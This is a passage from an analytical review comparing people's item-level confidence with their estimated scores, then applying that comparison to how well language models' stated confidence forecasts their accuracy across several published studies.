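The experiment rules out the claim that people are always less overconfident about frequencies than about probabilities. It is less informative about counts, because the participants judged other people, one question at a time, and never estimated their own score on a batch. Brenner and colleagues infer that the gap in quiz experiments arises because people use different evidence for the two judgments, since the gap vanished when the evidence was the same. Their design does not show what the different evidence is. They repeated the study with 86 people in Tel Aviv and again found overconfidence (76.9% confidence, 56.7% accuracy), but they asked only about individuals. Only the 39 Stanford students therefore provide evidence that the two formats match.

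### The guesses that people leave out

A simpler explanation is that people forget that some of their guesses will be right. Suppose a student answers 50 two-choice questions, knows 20 of the answers and guesses the other 30. About half of the guesses will be right, so the expected score is 20 + 15 = 35, or 70%. The student's average confidence is also 70% if they are 100% confident in each answer they know and 50% confident in each guess. But if they count only the answers they know, they will estimate a score of 20, or 40%. That is 30 points below their average confidence, even though their confidence on each question is accurate. This also explains how an estimate for the whole batch can be too low, which the sportscaster example does not.

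On this account, the gap should depend on the number of options. With four options per question, the student would get 7.5 of the 30 guesses right on average. The expected score would be 27.5, or 55%, and the gap would shrink to 15 points. If the student had to write the answers with no options, hardly any guesses would be right and the gap should almost disappear. Most of the human experiments used two options, where forgotten guesses matter most.

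*The confidence-frequency effect* (Fleisig and Zakay, 2014) reviews the evidence for this account. Some of Griffin and Tversky's participants reported that they had counted only the answers they were certain of. Liberman (2004) tested the idea directly. One group answered two-choice questions and then estimated what percentage they had got right. Another group did the same task but was advised that the estimate should be 50% or higher, because random answers would be right about half the time. The estimates were lower than averaged confidence without the advice, as usual, but higher with it.

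One sentence of advice can reverse the gap, which suggests that guessing is an important part of the explanation. But if guessing were the whole explanation, the advice would close the gap without reversing it. If the student in the example remembered the lucky guesses, the estimate would rise from 20 to 35, the same as the averaged confidence. The advice also ruled out any estimate below 50%, and mentioning that number may have raised estimates whether or not people thought about their guesses. Advice that explained guessing without giving a minimum would be a better test of the explanation.

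Keren made a related argument in 1991, based on the 50% floor of the confidence scale. The gap disappeared when he left out the counts below 50%, although Sniezek, Paese and Switzer had found a gap that the floor did not explain. Leaving out the lowest counts would reduce the gap whatever its cause, so Keren's result is weak evidence about that cause.

### How people arrive at a total

If beliefs about tests in general make people's estimates of how many they got right too low, the gap should be largest among people who rely on those beliefs. If people instead lose track of their less certain answers, the gap should be largest among those who try to add up their confidence in each answer.

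In a 1999 experiment that Fleisig and Zakay describe, Griffin and Buehler compared people who estimated their scores in different ways. Participants answered 20 two-choice questions, estimated their score and explained in writing how they had done so. The gap was largest among those who counted only the answers they were 100% sure of. It was smaller among those who counted the answers they were fairly sure of and added some for guesses, and smallest among those who considered the difficulty of the test, their own knowledge and their experience with similar tests.

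Fleisig and Zakay found a similar pattern in their own experiment. Forty students answered 40 two-choice questions on subjects taught in Israeli high schools, with no deliberately misleading items. They then estimated how many they had got right and explained how they reached that number. The table shows the results in percentages and percentage points.

| Students | Correct | Averaged confidence | Count estimate | Gap |
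|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 57.3 | 19.6 |
| 29 who used their confidences | 71.3 | 76.0 | 52.9 | 23.1 |
| 11 who did not | 70.0 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 10.6 |

The 11 students who did not use their confidences gave counts that were almost exactly right. This result and Griffin and Buehler's both count against the theory that memories of hard tests pull counts down. Neither is decisive, because the participants chose their own methods and described them only afterwards, when they may have been rationalizing. None of Fleisig and Zakay's students mentioned the test's difficulty, and those who ignored their confidences mostly wrote about their general chances or their ability, so Griffin and Buehler's experiment comes closer to testing the theory.

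Fleisig and Zakay also checked whether the students had forgotten their confidences. After giving their counts, the students recalled how many answers they had given at each confidence level. The averages calculated from these memories were 75.7% and 77.5%, depending on how the experimenters asked, and the true average was 76.9%. As a group, the students remembered enough to arrive at an average of about 77%, but the counts they had just given came to 57%.

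Participants remembered the extremes better. When the experimenters listed ranges of confidence, the number of answers participants recalled in each range correlated with the true number at 0.76 for complete certainty and 0.68 for pure guesses, but only 0.14 for confidence between 70% and 79%. Fleisig and Zakay propose that people estimate how many answers they got right by counting every answer they were sure of, adding about half of their guesses and ignoring everything in between. For someone who gives three answers at 100%, four at 50% and three at 70%, the confidences add up to 7.1, but this shortcut gives 3 + 2 = 5 because it leaves out the 2.1 from the answers at 70%.

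Unlike in the explanation based on forgotten guesses, people here include their guesses and leave out the answers they were moderately sure of. What students wrote about their methods gives the shortcut some support. Fifteen counted all their sure answers as correct, and 14 counted some of their guesses, but only two made a similar allowance for answers in the middle. In both explanations, the gap equals the total confidence of the omitted answers divided by the number of questions. This also fits the small gap that Gigerenzer and colleagues found in batches of two, where people are unlikely to lose track of an answer. A stricter test would apply the shortcut to each person's confidences and check whether it predicts that person's count.

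Research on perception also suggests that people judge their overall performance partly from their confidence in individual trials. Rouault, Dayan and Fleming found in 2019 that people's estimates of how well they do a task depend on that confidence and on whether they receive feedback.

General beliefs can still affect the total. *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* (2023) compared ordinary multiple-choice questions with questions that included "none of the above" as a wrong option. Students were equally confident in their individual answers to both types, but they rated their overall confidence lower for the questions with the extra option, which they also liked less. The proposed explanation is that students based their confidence in single answers on their knowledge of the subject, and their overall rating on their beliefs about the type of question. Each student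 saw both types, which may have encouraged them to compare the two. In the 1990s, Sniezek and colleagues and Schneider proposed that the two judgments use different sources of information, and this result supports that idea. Fleisig and Zakay reject it as too vague, and it does not predict which judgment will be higher. But people may well use both sources, in proportions that vary from person to person.

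### Overestimation and overprecision

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, argue that researchers have used the word "overconfidence" for several different errors. One is *overestimation*, believing that one did better than one did. A student who thinks five of ten quiz answers were right, when only three were, has overestimated the score. Another is *overprecision*, being too sure that one knows the truth. A person can be overprecise without overestimating. A student who is certain of having got exactly five answers right, but got seven, is overprecise and has underestimated the score.

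Confidence in a single answer combines two errors: being too certain of a belief and overestimating one's chance of success. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer that has a 70% chance of being right makes both. An estimate of how many answers are right measures only overestimation. If people are too sure of their individual beliefs but do not generally overestimate their scores, their average confidence will be higher than the share of answers they estimate they got right.

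A coherent judge who is too sure of the answers on average must also expect too high a score, so the two errors would occur together. Moore and Healy's distinction therefore clarifies what each question measures, but it does not explain why people's certainty about their answers isn't reflected in their estimates of the total. It also does not explain why those estimates are too low, since a person who merely avoided overestimation would get the score right.

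An experimenter cannot measure overprecision about the score from a single estimated count, but could do so by asking for the probability of every possible score, from none right to all right. The mean of that distribution would show whether the person overestimates the score, and its spread would show how certain the person is about it.

### How large the gap is and when it changes

Averaged confidence was higher than the count in nearly all of these experiments. Fleisig and Zakay cite Hoffrage's 2004 estimate that the gap is typically about 15 points. It was 18 points for May's students and almost 20 for Fleisig and Zakay's, similar to the gaps in the 1991 experiments with batches of 50. In 2011, Stone and colleagues also found the gap in tests of physical skill, so it is not limited to quizzes.

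The gap becomes much smaller in very short batches, however, and Liberman reversed it with one sentence of advice. It also differs greatly between people. In Fleisig and Zakay's experiment, the standard deviation of the count estimates was about 20 points, compared with seven for averaged confidence, so the average gap poorly predicts any one person's gap.

Most of these experiments tested students, who may not be typical. In *Doubly blessed*, Kavé found that older adults judged both their individual answers and their overall performance on a vocabulary test more accurately than young adults did. The quiz experiments also mostly used two-choice questions and asked participants for the count after they had answered, so they provide little evidence about questions with many possible answers or about counts given in advance.

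The gap also doesn't show which forecast to trust. May's study, Fleisig and Zakay's experiment and the four question sets of 1991 provide six comparisons with the true score. Averaged confidence was off by eight points on average, and the estimated count by ten. The midpoint between the two forecasts was off by five, because the true score usually lay between them. Six comparisons are too few to establish a rule, and the midpoint was almost ten points too low on the first set of city questions, where averaged confidence was nearly perfect.

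## What averaging a model's per-item confidence produces

For an averaged forecast, the model answers each question and states its confidence in the answer, and a program averages those confidence values. The model never estimates a total, so it cannot leave out its guesses or moderately confident answers, as people seem to do when they estimate one. Any error in the forecast must come from the individual confidence values.

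### Random errors cancel, shared errors stay

Suppose the model's true chance of being right on question i is pᵢ, and it states

cᵢ = pᵢ + b + eᵢ

where b is an error that all the stated numbers share and eᵢ is a random error, independent from one question to the next and zero on average. The average of the stated numbers is then the average of the true chances, plus b, plus the average of the random errors. If each random error has a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√n, which shrinks as the batch grows. The shared error stays the same size. The table assumes a random error of 20 points per question and a shared error of nine.

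| Questions | Random error left in the average | Shared error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 points | 9 points | 11.0 points |
| 100 | 2.0 points | 9 points | 9.2 points |
| 1,000 | 0.6 points | 9 points | 9.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 9 points | 9.0 points |

A firm with ten thousand contracts would get a forecast nine points too high, and repeating the exercise would give almost the same result each time.

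Some of the error in stated confidence looks random. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had two model families rate fixed answers to 100 trivia questions several times, using differently worded but equivalent prompts. The ratings changed by 4 to 8 points on average. If these changes were independent, the average over 100 questions would typically move by less than one point. But a new wording may also raise or lower all the ratings together, in which case the average moves as much as they do.

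Random errors can also bias the average, because confidence can't go below 0% or above 100%. A model with a 97% chance of being right can overstate that chance by at most three points but can understate it by much more. On a batch of very easy questions, the errors therefore can't fully cancel, and the average comes out too low.

### Too high on hard questions, too low on easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested five reasoning models, including GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six ordinary chat models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1. Reasoning models write out extended working before they answer. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and list their departures from it, such as a new scoring rule for one question set. They sent each question in its own prompt. For most question sets, the model reasoned briefly, answered, and stated its confidence in the same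 reply.

The table gives averages over the eleven models, calculated from each model's published results. The last column shows how much the signed error varied between models.

| Question set | Questions | Correct | Averaged confidence | Signed error | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | 995 | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 | −15 to +3 |
| SAT-EN (reading passages) | 173 | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 | −22 to +2 |
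| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 2,503 | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10.4 | −3 to +17 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 86 | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.4 | −15 to +55 |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 751 | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 | −4 to +27 |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 1,790 | 52.1% | 68.9% | +16.8 | +2 to +44 |

The paper's headline figures are 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. Weighting the six sets by their number of questions gives 81% and 72%, so the headline averages must use some other weighting or selection. Confidence exceeds accuracy by nine points in both cases.

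That nine-point average combines underestimates of accuracy on the two easiest sets with overestimates on the other four. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and it arises when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Subtracting nine points from every forecast would nearly correct the forecasts for BoolQ and LifeEval, but it would make the one for SAT-EN 21 points too low. Across the six sets, the average absolute error would fall only from 12.9 to 10.5 points.

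A more flexible formula might not do better. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 86% on the logic puzzles, where it got 36% right, and 79% on the reading passages, where it got 93% right. Any formula that gives a higher forecast for higher average confidence would predict greater accuracy on the puzzles than on the passages, so it can't correct both.

What matters is how hard a set is for the particular model. Four models got at least 95% of the logic puzzles right, and their signed errors ran from −15 to +4 points. The other seven got 29% to 45% right and overestimated themselves by 26 to 55 points. GPT-o3 was among the strong ones, with 97% correct, but its confidence averaged only 82%, below GPT-4o's. Anybody choosing between the two by averaged confidence would have picked the wrong one. (The puzzle set is small because the researchers kept only the questions that every model had answered in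 a readable form, 86 out of 230.)

The six sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual probability, so luck doesn't affect the scoring. The model's confidence that its guess was within one year averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, its confidence averaged 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

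Reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than chat models did. On a measure of how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty, where a model that ignored difficulty would score about 1, the reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. Some models may have memorized the life tables, but the pattern remained when all responses that showed signs of memorization were excluded.

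### Newer models

Models released since then still show the effect. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), all twelve models had a higher signed error on hard tasks than on standard ones, by 12 to 40 points. The Claude model's error rose from −2.5 to +19.6, and the GPT model's from +10.8 to +37.2.

GPT-5.6-sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, is an extreme case. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave the model a chart-reading quiz and 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, each asked three times. Its confidence averaged 98% on the charts, where it got 97% right, and 98.5% on the documents, where it got 83% right. When Sánchez added irrelevant files to the folder, its confidence still averaged 98%, but it got only 79% right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident on the charts (89% confidence, 97% right) and close on the original folder (92% confidence,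 89% right). The automatic grader rejected some correct answers to the document questions because of their format, so the true overestimates on those questions are probably smaller.

Other recent results vary widely between models. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. Eight of the 15 models had an expected calibration error (ECE) below ten points, so their average confidence was within ten points of their score. Claude Opus 4.6 underestimated itself on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 34 points, mostly because of overconfidence.

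On MMMU-Pro, a harder test that includes images, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that average confidence exceeded accuracy for all eight models tested, by 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by up to 60 for the others. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports overestimates of 60 to 78 points on the related MMLU-Pro, for models that got only 16% to 29% of questions right.

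A model trained to state accurate confidence can still be underconfident on easier tests and overconfident on harder ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one such model was underconfident on MATH-500 and overconfident on two harder mathematics tests. Adding a round of fine-tuning before this training reduced both errors.

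### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

The upward error may come partly from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after this training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It measured confidence from the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters. The training raised accuracy by about 4 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13. Putting the question in chat format raised ECE by almost 3 more points.

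They then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who gives it. They showed each trained model a question with one of its four options as the answer, either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn, and asked the model to rate its confidence in that answer. They repeated this for all four options. Confidence on a percentage scale was 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen model. For GPT-5.2, tested separately, it was 11 points.

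Exactly one of the four options is right, so the model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. They added up to about 198–315% when the options were presented as the model's own answers, depending on how the researchers asked, and to 135–243% when they were presented as the user's. The average confidence per option was 50–79% in the first case and 34–61% in the second, although only 25% of the options were correct. Attributing the answers to the user instead of the model therefore removed only part of the overconfidence.

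In this experiment the model had not chosen most of the answers it rated, so the sums can't be used to estimate how far off an ordinary averaged forecast would be. The effect also appeared on open-ended questions, where it was 8 to 16 percentage points. One prompt used the phrase "your answer" and the other "the answer", which may account for some of the effect.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. This should improve an averaged forecast that is too high, but it could worsen one that is already too low, as may happen on an easy batch.

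HaluEval has a related problem. Michael and colleagues gave the models ready-made answers, about half of them false, and told them the answers were their own. The 17-point overestimate may partly come from this. It is also not a forecast of the models' own accuracy, because they didn't answer any questions.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

Alternatively, the stated number may measure something other than the chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Kumaran later showed each model its answer again and had it either submit the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran did not tell the models about this second stage before they gave their ratings. The study tested four reasoning models and four others on up to four sets of difficult questions.

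Kumaran used AUROC to compare how well confidence predicted whether an answer was correct and whether it was submitted or withheld. For correctness, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For the decision to submit or withhold, it compares submitted answers with withheld ones in the same way. Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. The two AUROCs were about equal when confidence was read from the probabilities of the answer options.

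This difference alone proves little, because it could arise even if confidence reflected only evidence about correctness. If a model submits every answer whose confidence exceeds some threshold, its confidence will predict the decision better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. In the models without extended reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

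The test assumes that the option probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about correctness. This is less plausible for the reasoning models, whose stated confidence predicted correctness better than the option probabilities did in four of the seven cases where the two could be compared. But evidence from inside one model, Gemma 4, also supports the test's result. A simple classifier using the model's internal state just after it answered predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66.

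Kumaran's results don't show that averaged confidence is too high, because adding ten points to every confidence would leave AUROC unchanged. They do suggest why the average might be far too high or too low. If a model's confidence reflects its readiness to submit an answer, the average predicts the share of answers it would submit. On one question set, the four models without extended reasoning got between 54% and 65% right but were willing to submit between 28% and 91% of their answers. Kumaran did not check whether the models' averaged confidences were closer to their submission rates than to their accuracy.

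The text a model writes before answering may itself affect the model's confidence. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, identified phrases that tend to precede high confidence and told seven models to avoid them. In the small Phi-4 model, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 28.5 to 12.8 points while accuracy hardly changed. They mainly measured confidence by the probabilities models assigned to the answer options, so the effect on confidence that models state as a number may differ.

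### Asking for the numbers in other ways

A researcher can ask the model for a probability for every option and then *normalize* the answers, dividing each by their sum so that they add up to 100%. Suppose a model, asked about each option separately, gives 90% to its choice and 36% to each of the other three. The sum is 198%, so normalizing cuts the confidence in its choice to 45%. If the model gets 70% of such questions right, normalizing turns an overestimate of 20 points into an underestimate of 25.

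For SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR, Michael and colleagues asked for a number for every option in one prompt and told the models to make the numbers add up to 1, so normalizing only had to correct small errors. For the other three sets, they asked for a single number. All three single-number sets produced overestimates, while SciQ and SAT-EN produced underestimates. The format may be part of the reason, but SciQ and SAT-EN were also the easiest sets, and the logic puzzles in LSAT-AR produced the largest overestimate of all six sets despite using the all-option format. Asking the same questions in both formats would separate the effect of format from that of difficulty.

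*Beyond Confidence* also had the models rate their ability to do each task. For 11 of the 12 models, forecasts based on these ratings had a smaller signed error on the standard tasks than forecasts based on confidence, although the improvement was often slight. For the GPT model, the error fell from 10.8 points to 0.4.

The average may also depend on whether the model rates the whole batch in one conversation or each answer in a new one. In one conversation the model can see its earlier ratings, so an unusually high first rating may pull up the later ones, which would make the random errors correlated. If each error has a standard deviation of 20 points and any two have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average's error never falls below 6.3 points, however long the batch. Repeating the batch in several new conversations, with the questions in a different order, and averaging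 the results would reduce this error but not a bias that all the conversations share. None of the experiments above used both methods on the same answers, so the size of the correlation is unknown.

A new conversation can also leave out the answer and ask how likely the model is to get the question right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* calls this probability expected accuracy. Asking for it instead makes little difference to the averaged forecast. If the model gets a question right in half of its attempts, perfect estimates for individual answers would be 100% for the right ones and 0% for the wrong ones, while a perfect estimate of expected accuracy would be 50% every time, so both would average 50% over many attempts.

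Researchers also have to decide how to treat questions the model refuses to answer. Michael and colleagues left them out. *ConfidenceBench* replaces each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are.

### Forecasting accuracy without an answer key

Most of these studies focus on calibration and also report the average confidence. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) tested averaged confidence as a forecast of accuracy on new tasks. The study used four models, small by today's standards, on two collections of multiple-choice tasks. It took confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options instead of asking the models to state it.

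Forecasts from averaged confidence missed the true accuracy by 5 to 13 points on average, depending on the model and the collection. The model's average accuracy on other tasks was a better forecast in four of the eight combinations. In two of the eight, averaged confidence was at least as accurate as testing the model on 32 labeled examples, and in three others it was as accurate as testing on 16.

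Fu and colleagues trained a second, much smaller model on tasks with known answers to predict accuracy from the full spread of confidences on a task. Its forecasts were better in many cases, and on average about as good as estimates from 40 labeled examples. This method can correct errors that subtracting a fixed amount cannot, but it requires labeled tasks that resemble the new one.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* uses confidence only to sort the outputs into groups, then checks a sample from each group instead of using the average confidence as a forecast. Suppose a model classifies 10,000 contracts, 8,000 of them with at least 90% confidence. A lawyer checks 100 from this group and 100 from the rest, and finds 85 correct in the first sample and 40 in the second. The estimated accuracy is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40% = 76%. This estimate would be the same if every stated confidence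 were ten points too high, as long as the groups stayed the same.

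## Count estimates and item confidence compared on the same questions

Xu and colleagues asked models for both kinds of forecast on the same questions. They wanted to improve calibration and never calculated the confidence-frequency gap, but their published averages are enough to calculate it for four models and to set an upper limit on it for a fifth.

### Three prompts and nine sets of questions

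The nine question sets covered physics, chemistry and biology, each at high-school, college and expert level. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert questions came from GPQA, a multiple-choice test written by people who have a PhD or are working toward one. The main experiments used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which were all released in the first half of 2024 and are far behind current models.

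The prompt for per-item confidence was "Read the question, provide your answer, and report your confidence in this answer". For the after-the-fact count, the model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. For the answer-free count, the model only estimated how many of the ten it could answer. It answered the questions in response to a separate prompt, using only letters.

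Two things complicate the comparison. The per-item prompt mentions a single question, but the paper also describes putting ten questions in each prompt, so it is unclear whether a model could see the other nine when it rated an answer. Each condition also produced its own answers, so the three forecasts refer to different scores. The difference is negligible for GPT-4o, which averaged 68% or 69% correct in all three conditions, but large for Mixtral 8x7B, one of four further models in the paper's appendix. On high-school biology, Mixtral got 83% right when it rated each answer and 82% when it gave only letters, but 25% when it answered ten questions and estimated its score in the same reply. Guessing would also give 25%, so Mixtral may have confused the format, or the scoring program may have misread its replies.

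### A mix-up in the published averages

Xu and colleagues compared the prompts by expected calibration error (ECE). Their table lists the ECE for each of the nine sets and the average over all nine, but it swaps the averages for Claude 3 and GPT-4o in both the preprint and the published version. For example, GPT-4o's nine values for per-item confidence average 23.2 points, but the table lists 33.2, which is Claude 3's average.

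The mistake also affects the paper's main claims about GPT-4o. According to the text, the answer-free count cut GPT-4o's average ECE by 58.4% compared with per-item confidence and by 63.8% compared with the after-the-fact count. The reductions calculated from GPT-4o's own values are 43% and 26%. The following table shows averages recalculated from the nine sets, arranged by what the model estimated and whether it had already answered.

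| Average ECE, in points | Model answers | Model does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each answer | GPT-4o 23.2, Claude 3 33.2, Llama 3 27.0 | Not tested |
| Count out of ten | GPT-4o 17.9, Claude 3 38.7, Llama 3 24.7 | GPT-4o 13.2, Claude 3 13.8, Llama 3 14.5 |

The answer-free count had the lowest average error for all three models. For this count, the model estimates a total instead of giving a confidence on each question, and it doesn't answer the questions first. The after-the-fact count, which the model gives after answering, separates the effects of these two changes. Using it instead of per-item confidence lowered the error by 5.3 points for GPT-4o and 2.3 for Llama 3, but raised it by 5.5 for Claude 3. Dropping the answers then lowered the error by 4.6 points for GPT-4o, 10.2 for Llama 3 and 24.9 for Claude 3. Most of the improvement for Llama 3, and all of it for Claude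 3, therefore came from dropping the answers.

Even these steps each change more than one thing. As explained earlier, ECE is calculated over single answers for confidences but over whole batches for counts, which can lower the ECE for counts even if the forecasts are no better. The two count prompts also differ in wording, with one using "were answered correctly" and the other "you can answer correctly". A model might respond differently to a question about its ability than to one about its results.

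The per-item figures also depend heavily on the prompt. When Xu and colleagues instead asked for the model's best few guesses and a probability for each, the average ECE fell to 21.7 points for GPT-4o, 17.2 for Llama 3 and 16.3 for Claude 3. The answer-free count was then less than three points better for Llama 3 and Claude 3, a difference that the change of unit alone could produce. It was still substantially better for GPT-4o, by 8.5 points.

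### The gap itself

For the four models in the appendix, Xu and colleagues published average forecasts as well as errors. The table shows the means over the nine sets, in percent. The share correct comes from the ordinary per-item prompt.

| Model | Correct | Averaged confidence | Averaged confidence, several guesses | After-the-fact count | Answer-free count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 98.6 | 91.9 | 96.1 | 84.4 |
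| Llama 3 8B | 48.3 | 83.0 | 74.8 | 83.0 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 63.8 | 87.8 | 79.1 | 87.8 | 79.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 52.2 | 89.3 | 79.3 | 86.3 | 81.6 |

With the ordinary prompt, the gap between average confidence and the count estimated after answering was about zero for the two Llama models, 2.5 points for Gemma and 3.0 for Mixtral. These gaps are much smaller than the roughly 15 points that people typically show when they estimate their score after answering.

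Two forecasts that agree on average can still differ on individual sets. For Llama 3.2 90B, the gap ranged from +8 points on college physics to −10 on expert biology. Some of the agreement may also come from a model repeating the same estimates. A model that gives 80% for any question and 8 out of 10 for any batch has no gap, but its forecasts don't distinguish easy questions from hard ones. Llama 3 70B seems to have come close to this. On four of the nine sets, its accuracy and the ECE of its after-the-fact counts add up to exactly 80%, as they would if it had estimated 8 out of 10 every time.

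When the model estimated the count without first answering the questions, its estimates were 8 to 14 points lower than its averaged confidence, which is closer to the human gap. But the model stated its confidence after answering, whereas people in the human experiments made both judgments after answering.

Xu and colleagues did not publish GPT-4o's average confidence on the science questions, but it can't have exceeded the model's accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE). That limit averages 91.4% over the nine sets. GPT-4o's count estimates averaged 85.1% when it had answered the questions first and 80.1% when it had not, so its average confidence could have been higher than these estimates by at most about 6 and 11 points, respectively.

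Claude 3 may have had a negative gap. By the same reasoning, its averaged confidence was at most 88.6%. If its after-the-fact count estimates were always too high, they averaged about 93%, at least five points above its averaged confidence.

The choice of per-item prompt can change the sign of the gap. The prompt for several guesses lowered averaged confidence by 7 to 10 points in all four models in the table, which put it 4 to 9 points below the after-the-fact count in every case. Compared with the answer-free count, it was 7 points higher for Gemma, 3 higher for Llama 3 8B, about equal for Llama 3.2 90B and 2 lower for Mixtral. In the second experiment of Gigerenzer and colleagues, by contrast, changing the confidence scale altered people's overconfidence by only about two points. Testing whether a model has a gap therefore requires more than one per-item prompt.

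Most of the drop in the answer-free counts came from the expert questions. On these, Llama 3 8B's answer-free count was 21 points below its averaged confidence, compared with 6 points on the other sets. The gaps were 20 and 11 points for Gemma, and 15 and 4 for Mixtral. GPT-4o's gaps were at most 26 points on the expert questions and at most 4 on the rest. Even without answering, these models gave lower counts for the harder expert questions, and their counts fell much more than their confidences did. The exception was Llama 3.2 90B, whose answer-free count was exactly 80% on seven of the nine sets, although it got from 33% to 95% of the questions right.

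Lower counts were more accurate here because all the forecasts were too high. The answer-free count was still too high by about 12 points for GPT-4o, 20 for Llama 3.2 90B, 26 for Llama 3 8B, 28 for Gemma and 31 for Mixtral. The midpoint of the two forecasts was a reasonable guess for people, whose true score usually lay between them, but for these models it would be worse than the answer-free count alone because the true score lay below both.

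### Shorter batches and open questions

Xu and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o experiment with the questions in random order and with batches of five. The random order changed the average counts by less than half a point. In batches of five, the after-the-fact count rose from 85.1% to 91.5%, and its signed error from +17 to +23 points. The answer-free count rose from 80.1% to 83.8%, and its signed error from +12 to +16 points. Xu and colleagues report no substantial differences, which is true of the random order but not of the batches of five.

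GPT-4o's after-the-fact count was 91.5%, which left almost no room for a positive gap. Shorter batches also raised the counts and shrank the gap in the human experiments. One possible reason is that GPT-4o reports the most likely score instead of the average one. If it is 85% sure of each answer and treats the questions as independent, the most likely score is 9 out of 10 in a batch of ten, but 5 out of 5 in a batch of five. The shorter batch would then raise the count from 90% to 100% without any change in confidence.

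GPT-4o also answered 100 questions from each of two tests without multiple-choice options. The method made little difference on NaturalQuestions, where accuracy was 74%. Averaged confidence was 77.2%, the after-the-fact count was 78% and the answer-free count was 75%. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o got 31% to 36% right. Averaged confidence was 87%, the after-the-fact count was 78% and the answer-free count was 25%. Leaving out the answers therefore changed the count from a 42-point overestimate to an 11-point underestimate.

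On SimpleQA, the gap between averaged confidence and the answer-free count was 62 points, far larger than on any science set. People may show such a gap partly because they forget that some of their guesses will be right, but this can't explain a large gap on questions where a guess almost never succeeds. The result needs repeating because it is based on ten batches and the figures published with it are inconsistent, as noted earlier.

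### Easy questions and what ECE hides

The answer-free count had a larger error than per-item confidence on high-school and college biology, the easiest sets, where Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B got about 90% of the questions right. Using the count instead of per-item confidence raised ECE on the high-school questions from 2.3 to 11.3 points for Claude 3 and from 2.1 to 10.3 for Llama 3. On the college questions, it raised ECE from 4.2 to 17.1 for Claude 3 and from 1.4 to 17.1 for Llama 3.

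ECE measures the size of errors but not their direction. On the college questions, though, the errors must include a good deal of underestimation. A model that gets 90% right can overestimate its score by at most 10 points on average, because a forecast can't exceed 100%. At least 7 of the 17 points in Llama 3's ECE, and at least 6 of the points in Claude 3's, therefore come from counts that were too low. If all the errors were underestimates, both models expected to get about 72% or 73% right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the answers may cause underconfidence on easy tasks, and they describe the two models' confidence as fairly flat across levels of difficulty. If confidence changes little with difficulty, lowering it to suit hard questions makes it too low on easy ones.

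On college biology, Llama 3.2 90B's answer-free count was 80%, but it got 95% right. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Large Language Models*, an earlier abstract on the same method, reports that larger models underestimate their accuracy on simple tasks, while small ones are overconfident on all tasks. GPT-4o doesn't fit that description because its answer-free count was too high on all nine sets, including college biology, where it estimated 97% and got 95%.

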